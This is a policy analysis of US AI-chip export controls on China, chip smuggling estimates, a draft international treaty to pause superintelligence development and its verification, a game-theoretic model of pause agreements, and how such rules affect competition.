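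The controls denied third-tier countries the fastest machines for some years, but otherwise mostly made them wait until ordinary machines were as fast. American exporters had to do more paperwork and were sometimes fined. An IBM subsidiary, for example, paid $8.5 million in 1998 for selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The controls also helped national computer programmes. After the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, India set up its own development centre in 1988 and unveiled a machine in 1991. But in 1998 GAO still believed that Russian, Chinese and Indian computers had limited capabilities.

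As hardware improves, more harmless machines exceed a fixed limit, so exporters ask the government to raise it. Thresholds for AI also face this problem, but better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, so the government might have to lower the limit even as more ordinary machines exceed it.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and data-transfer speed. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, cut its A100 chip's data-transfer speed by a third and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

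A year later the bureau replaced the test for data exchange with one for performance density, or computing power relative to chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the rated speed of its H100 but more memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted the H20 too.

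Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the next expansion, which in December 2024 added more foreign-made products and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide, favoured 18 allied countries and capped chip sales to many others. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

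The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 but lifted it in July. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip. IFP says their ostensible reason was to promote domestic chips.

### The H200 and the rule on rented computing

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and chips passing through it faced a 25 per cent tariff. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips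 each. The companies held back after guidance from their own government, whose officials reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so Beijing was keeping out nearly as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought in over two years.

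The day before Nvidia's announcement, the American government had released a rule to restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which they had been doing mainly in Southeast Asia. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, less than a tenth of the smallest cluster likely to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

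CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has also suggested the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The H200 was likewise two generations old when Nvidia stopped shipping it. American policy on finished chips has therefore moved from denying them to China towards delaying their sale.

### How many chips smugglers delivered

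Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers estimate them from court cases, journalism and online sales. Epoch AI uses two methods. The first starts with alleged shipments of banned chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusts for false allegations, shipments that never arrived and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch combines them into an estimate of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI compute.

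It compares this result with two earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators find. Epoch's median guess of 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before the other adjustments, 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators find 80 per cent of smuggling, and 3 million if they find 10 per cent.

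Two other pieces of evidence suggest large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

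The central estimate is that smugglers may have supplied China with about as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025, though they spread it over many buyers. That would be only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. The controls failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they kept China from buying as many as American companies did.

American prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers, usually after the chips had gone. In the largest case, they accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China.

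### What China makes itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch's range. These figures compare rated speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

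Much of this output still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. About a third of the chips Epoch expects for 2026 would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei has only Chinese memory once the stockpile runs out, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

China is expanding its memory production quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. If Huawei were limited to Chinese memory, it would therefore catch up very slowly, with Nvidia's advantage in total computing power (the product of the two) falling from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold.

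The chip shortage has affected Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. Epoch's import data suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

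### Did the controls preserve the gap or speed up substitution?

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The opposite view is that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American chips. Nvidia's H20 sales in China had fallen to zero by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the shift could eventually put China at the centre of AI worldwide. It says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

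Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different rules. The restrictions on finished chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment kept it from making enough chips for them. If a government lifted only the restrictions on memory and equipment, Chinese chips would probably replace Nvidia's much faster.

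It is hard to say how large the gap in compute would be without controls. China once accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei will make. But Chinese companies might not have been able to afford that many. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and part of the gap exists because they have less money to spend. High black-market prices show that Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get, but not how many more.

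American officials approved H200 sales to China partly to slow its move to its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This has mostly failed, because Beijing discouraged or blocked purchases of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them. Years of American restrictions may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, or it might have protected Huawei anyway. Either way, relaxing the controls now would do less to stop China from switching to its own chips than keeping them loose from the start might have.

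The chip controls have achieved more than the controls on encryption and computers did, probably mainly because advanced chips depend on so few suppliers. Anyone with a computer and some mathematics could write encryption software or connect ordinary machines into a cluster. An advanced AI chip needs equipment and memory that only a handful of companies can make, all of them in the United States or countries friendly to it. Even so, Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by only three to four years until at least 2030. The controls delay China's access to a given level of chip performance by a few years, but they have a larger and more lasting effect on the number of chips it can get.

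### Who paid for the chip controls

When the United States restricted the H20, Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion and later booked about $4.5 billion. Its H20 sales then fell by $4 billion in one quarter, but Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that its data-centre computing revenue was still 50 per cent higher than a year before. Nvidia could sell most of its chips to other customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rule on renting could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. Nvidia replied that it expects no effect on revenue because its backlog of orders is so long. If so, the controls benefit its other customers, who get chips sooner.

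Allies and third countries have fewer ways to make up their losses. South Korean memory makers lost Chinese customers, and buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now need licences because of what others might do with their chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia had gained from the earlier rules, because Chinese companies that could not import chips rented them there instead. Most of these companies apparently thought this was legal. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the American government now maintains that such renting has been illegal since 2023, so companies that looked for a legal route may face the same restrictions as those that did not.

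Chinese AI developers have faced higher prices, less convenient software and delays. Some of their money went to Huawei, which expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Some also went to smugglers. Epoch thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The cases it lists involve hardware worth almost $5 billion at roughly the manufacturer's prices, so if the allegations are true and all the chips were sold at those markups, middlemen took in about $2.5 billion to $5 billion more than the hardware cost.

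## How a restriction on AI could be checked and enforced

Export controls can stop chips at the border, but a cap on AI training also has to cover chips a country already owns, and its rivals will want proof of how it uses them. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at MIRI and want governments to adopt something like it, so they have a reason to be optimistic about enforcement, but they admit it has several gaps.

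### Defining the forbidden activity

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is no use as a legal test on its own, because nobody could safely test for that capability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A lower threshold, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, is safer to test but easier to dispute. A company could argue for months about whether its model matched human performance "across a broad range of tasks" and keep using the model in the meantime.

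Scher and colleagues therefore add a presumption: the treaty would treat anyone who exceeds certain computing limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model could do. The limits are as follows, with computing costs on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of $140 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

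- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (about $1.4 million).
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training (about $140,000).
- Developers need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP (about $14,000), and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because improving methods allow the same amount of computation to produce more capable models. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

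A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on outcomes, but it forbids some harmless models and allows some dangerous ones. The draft addresses the first problem by exempting things like medical tools and self-driving cars. The second problem is harder to solve. For example, the limit on further training would let a developer train the open-weight Kimi K3 on about 6 billion more tokens, 60 times as many as in the earlier example of an illegal developer. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall models that anyone can download, and try only to prevent large modifications.

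They also had trouble defining AI. Their definition may be broad enough to cover a spellchecker, but a narrow one would encourage researchers to look for a route to superintelligence that it didn't cover.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each country has 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. It must also file a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Companies keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it and use it remotely.

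Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a cluster of that size could complete a 10²² FLOP training run in a week but would need two years for 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone evading the rule would therefore want to link many small clusters, which is one reason the draft bans research on training across scattered sites.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The police could trace some of these through sales records and interviews with technicians, but only in countries whose governments want to find them.

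A government that wants to hide chips is a bigger problem. Inspectors could not rely on sales records to count China's chips, because many were smuggled. If China hid 5 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates it owns, it would have 33,000 hidden, enough to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about three months. It would probably have to spread them over several sites to avoid detection.

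New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes one type of machine needed to produce them. Under the draft, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan's diplomatic position makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and could accept chip inspections in a similar way.

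Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Someone evading the restriction can split a training run among many small buildings but still needs the chips.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses such as answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the methods for this in late 2024 and found that most needed years of development. The table gives their view of the main methods at that time.

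| Method | How it works | State of development in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Inspectors count the chips and make sure none leave | Ready, if the host grants access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees report forbidden work or answer questions about it | Likely to work, with strong precedent |
| Slow connections | Groups of chips can send out text but cannot train a model together efficiently | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
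| Secure processor beside each chip | It records what the chip does, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to fit it |
| Location reporting | The time a chip takes to answer distant servers shows roughly where it is | Needs better protection against forged answers |
| Repeating declared work | Inspectors rerun some computations to see whether the owner described them truthfully | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

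A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips. They thought it would take another two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a government cheating in secret.

Inspectors could also check how the chips were used. The owner would declare what each chip did, the inspectors would verify as much as they could, and the site would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 88 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out such a run.

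If inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch off the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement need not wait until every device in the table is ready. But more access also exposes more secrets, so the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This makes inspections easier for armed forces to accept, but it also gives a government an obvious place to cheat.

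Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking what people do with existing ones. Scher and colleagues could largely set the second problem aside in 2025, because it was not obvious that the models of that time could do much to advance AI research. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, inspectors would also need to monitor how people use existing models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

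### Checking a restriction on research

The draft restricts research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered sites. Nobody may fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

Hardware inspections alone cannot enforce a restriction on AI development. About half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models needed no more than eight H100 chips. Scher (2026) knows of no way to find every cluster of that size (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

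Enforcement would also depend on monitoring researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. He lists 28 ways to check on researchers or make violations less likely, and gives priority to whistleblowers for secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a secret state project would need protection as well as money, so Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening staff.

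Known AI companies could have permanent on-site auditors, like the inspectors American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. An AI system could also read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI.

The draft's rules on medium-sized training runs would also help detect forbidden research. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the code in person, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be a sign that someone had done such research.

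Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Progress would probably fall by less, because the first researchers on a problem usually contribute more than the last. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for compute, a tenth of the effort gives about a third of the speed. A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would then become roughly a twofold one. At that rate, on the earlier estimates, 100 chips could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model after about six years.

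If AI systems take over most research, the number of human experts will matter less. An AI that does research is easy to copy and could perhaps run on ordinary computers, where it would be harder to find than a person. But monitoring an AI raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a scientist.

In the United States, a ban on publishing research might also violate free speech. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped a case against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. The 1999 appeals court ruling on encryption code suggests that a similar rule for AI would face a serious challenge.

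### Catching and answering a violation

The draft relies mostly on countries' own intelligence services to discover violations, and forbids countries to interfere with one another's satellites and other monitoring. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

However, an executive council must unanimously approve each challenge inspection and any action against a violation, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block inspections on its own territory and action against its own violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has ever requested one. Scher and colleagues instead expect the United States and China to monitor each other independently,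 with access to everything the technical body collects. A refusal to admit inspectors would also be a warning sign.

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to answer it. The treaty's council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorizes "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any party with credible evidence may take these actions, and in an emergency it does not have to try sanctions first. The council reviews the actions afterwards. The parties promise not to retaliate against justified actions, but countries outside the treaty have made no such promise.

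### A pause that gets harder to protect

Whether countries would comply depends partly on what they gain from the agreement and what it costs to monitor. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries that agree to pause for 36 months, though either may secretly continue.

In his main example, each country values surviving at 1 and having full control of AI at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

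- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the second gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

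If monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of discovering it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, *mw* must be at least 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is what it gains when both pause instead of racing. The agreement therefore works only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383 / 1.5, or about 6.9 months.

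Gan sets the window equal to the time a follower needs to overtake the frozen leader. The window starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries add chips during the pause, even though the gap between their best models stays the same.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
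| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring exceeds the gain it protects after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until at least month 31.8, where the model stops because a follower would no longer have time to overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign, because they would have to spend 1.72 at the outset to protect a gain of 1.5.

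### What the 18.9 months depend on

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the date comes from numbers Gan chose, and he says no evidence guides his values for survival and control. Other reasonable assumptions change the result a good deal:

- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts 10.9 months.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, it also lasts 10.9 months.
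- If the leader might cheat too, and growing compute shortens the time the follower has to respond, it lasts 12.4 months. (The main example fixes that time at 12 months.)
- If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, the agreement never works.
- If both countries do the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

Governments' beliefs about the danger also affect whether the agreement can be enforced. The main example puts the risk from a race at 40 per cent, whereas the rest of Gan's scenario implies 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable, but the agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Fear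 of AI may make a treaty easier to keep, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but in this model it also weakens the threat that enforces the treaty.

If a race carries a risk of only 28 per cent, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

The level of monitoring in the table makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times its gain. Governments might well insist on roughly that much monitoring if a single successful violation could cause a catastrophe.

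Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring. He leaves out the loss of security from transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. If inspections also revealed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, a fifth of the gain from cooperating, each would spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, and the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, the countries would not sign.

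Several other simplifications in the model probably matter. Monitoring never produces a false alarm, and the countries do not renegotiate or renew the agreement. Repeated renewal might improve compliance, since a country that wants future agreements has more reason to keep the present one. Falling behind temporarily also counts as a decisive loss in the model, although in Gan's scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting.

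Scher and colleagues' draft allows the council to limit the production of AI chips. This could stop the response window from shrinking, because in Gan's model the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. The limit would also make access to existing AI slower and more expensive for customers.

### Ending or leaving the agreement

A five-year pause would last longer than the agreement in nearly all of Gan's examples, and Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave, and that none specified conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

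Finke wants a rule that relaxes the limits only when the danger has actually fallen, even though companies will try to meet the rule's wording without serving its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger, and developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts and may refuse to let them decide. As a compromise, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organization founded at the start would set conditions for safe development.

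Finke would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just bought enough chips to match its members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that withdraws, so they require it to remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves.

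A great power that left the agreement because it thought its survival was at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips. Sanctions might not force it to, since they did not bring North Korea back into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would make withdrawal less dangerous for other countries, but would also let a rival turn off a large part of a country's economy.

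### Countries that do not sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Their draft agreement therefore encourages other countries to join by normally letting only members buy AI chips. Members of the Montreal Protocol similarly refused to trade CFCs with outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could cut off that access too.

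This would put strong pressure on most countries, because so few companies make advanced chips, but less on a country that already had a large stock or was willing to spend many years building its own industry. The draft treaty's last resort is force, which is a much less believable threat against a country outside the treaty that has nuclear weapons. Countries that join would also have to accept rules that only the United States and China can amend, at least until those two admit other members to the council.

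### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A repressive government could misuse the powers needed to enforce a ban. It would have a list of the country's AI researchers, legal grounds to watch them, and control over where large computers operate. Scher and colleagues concede this, and propose to limit abuse by defining officials' powers narrowly, involving several countries, and making enforcement more transparent. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

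The comparison between surveillance and dictatorship holds only if a superintelligence would obey its builder, yet the proposal's main argument for the treaty is that nobody knows how to make it do so. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near also has less reason to accept guaranteed surveillance now in exchange for protection from a dictatorship that is a distant prospect. The proposed safeguards would help most in countries with independent courts. In an authoritarian state, asylum for whistleblowers may be the only safeguard that means much, and it would help only those who manage to leave.

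Enforcement could also start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that countries already use force against weapons programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did against Iran in 2025. They argue that stating in advance when force may be used strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. The draft forbids using protective actions to seize territory or change a regime, and requires each attacker to say publicly what would make it stop.

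But such rules do not protect a country that others wrongly suspect. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes years before the United States invaded in 2003. Secret AI research would be harder to disprove, because it can take place on a few machines that look like any others. Mistakes become more likely as the time to respond shrinks, because the longer a government spends checking an alarm, the less time it has to act.

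## Which companies gain and lose from a restriction

Even if governments could enforce a restriction on AI equally well against every company, it would hurt some companies more than others and might benefit a few. Some critics of pacing suspect that it is meant to benefit those few. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, calls Amodei's September proposals a "massive boon" to incumbents like his own company. A rule can favour some companies by imposing costs that small firms struggle to bear, by protecting companies that are already ahead, or by letting competitors agree not to compete.

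### How a rule shifts advantage

Many compliance costs depend little on a company's size. If risk assessments, audits and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The costs could be much higher. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 1 per cent of the larger developer's revenue and twice the smaller one's. But no law requires anything so expensive, and evaluators would have less to examine at a small company.

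Limits on new development can protect the leading companies even if compliance costs nothing. Under the low training limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies that already owned larger models could keep selling them, but no newcomer could legally train a rival model from scratch.

Other limits hurt the leading company most. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100, a follower's scores 80, and each company normally gains 20 points a year. A law that forbids only models scoring above 100 would let the follower catch up within a year, and the leader would then have to compete on price. If the law stopped all training instead, the leader would stay 20 points ahead for as long as the law lasted. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model can help with research would also mainly restrict companies at the frontier.

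Coordination can help every company that takes part, at the expense of customers. Two developers might each spend $8 billion a year on new models, mainly to stop the other from taking their customers. If they agree to halve this spending, each saves $4 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other. Their customers pay the same prices for models that improve more slowly. In a prisoner's dilemma over safety, the same restraint would make both companies safer, so an agreement can reduce a shared danger and also work like a cartel.

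### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Few studies have measured how AI rules affect competition, but economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in detail. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to any company that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

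*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and 47 per cent fewer new apps appeared after the GDPR took effect. Of 650 German app developers surveyed for the paper, 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

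Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within four quarters fell nearly as much as the number of launches. The missing apps therefore seem to include many that users would have wanted. This suggests that developers often can't predict which apps will succeed, since otherwise higher costs would deter only the unpromising ones and the number of hits would barely change. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

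A critique published by the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, after ten years without a purge on that scale. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared in one day in March 2018, before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, much the same as before.

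The critique seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of existing apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store. That finding is still uncertain because the law applied so widely that there were hardly any unaffected apps to compare with. Launches began to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it, or perhaps because the market was maturing.

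Fewer apps do not necessarily mean that large companies gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tested this among the vendors that provide websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like French users, and recorded which vendors each site used.

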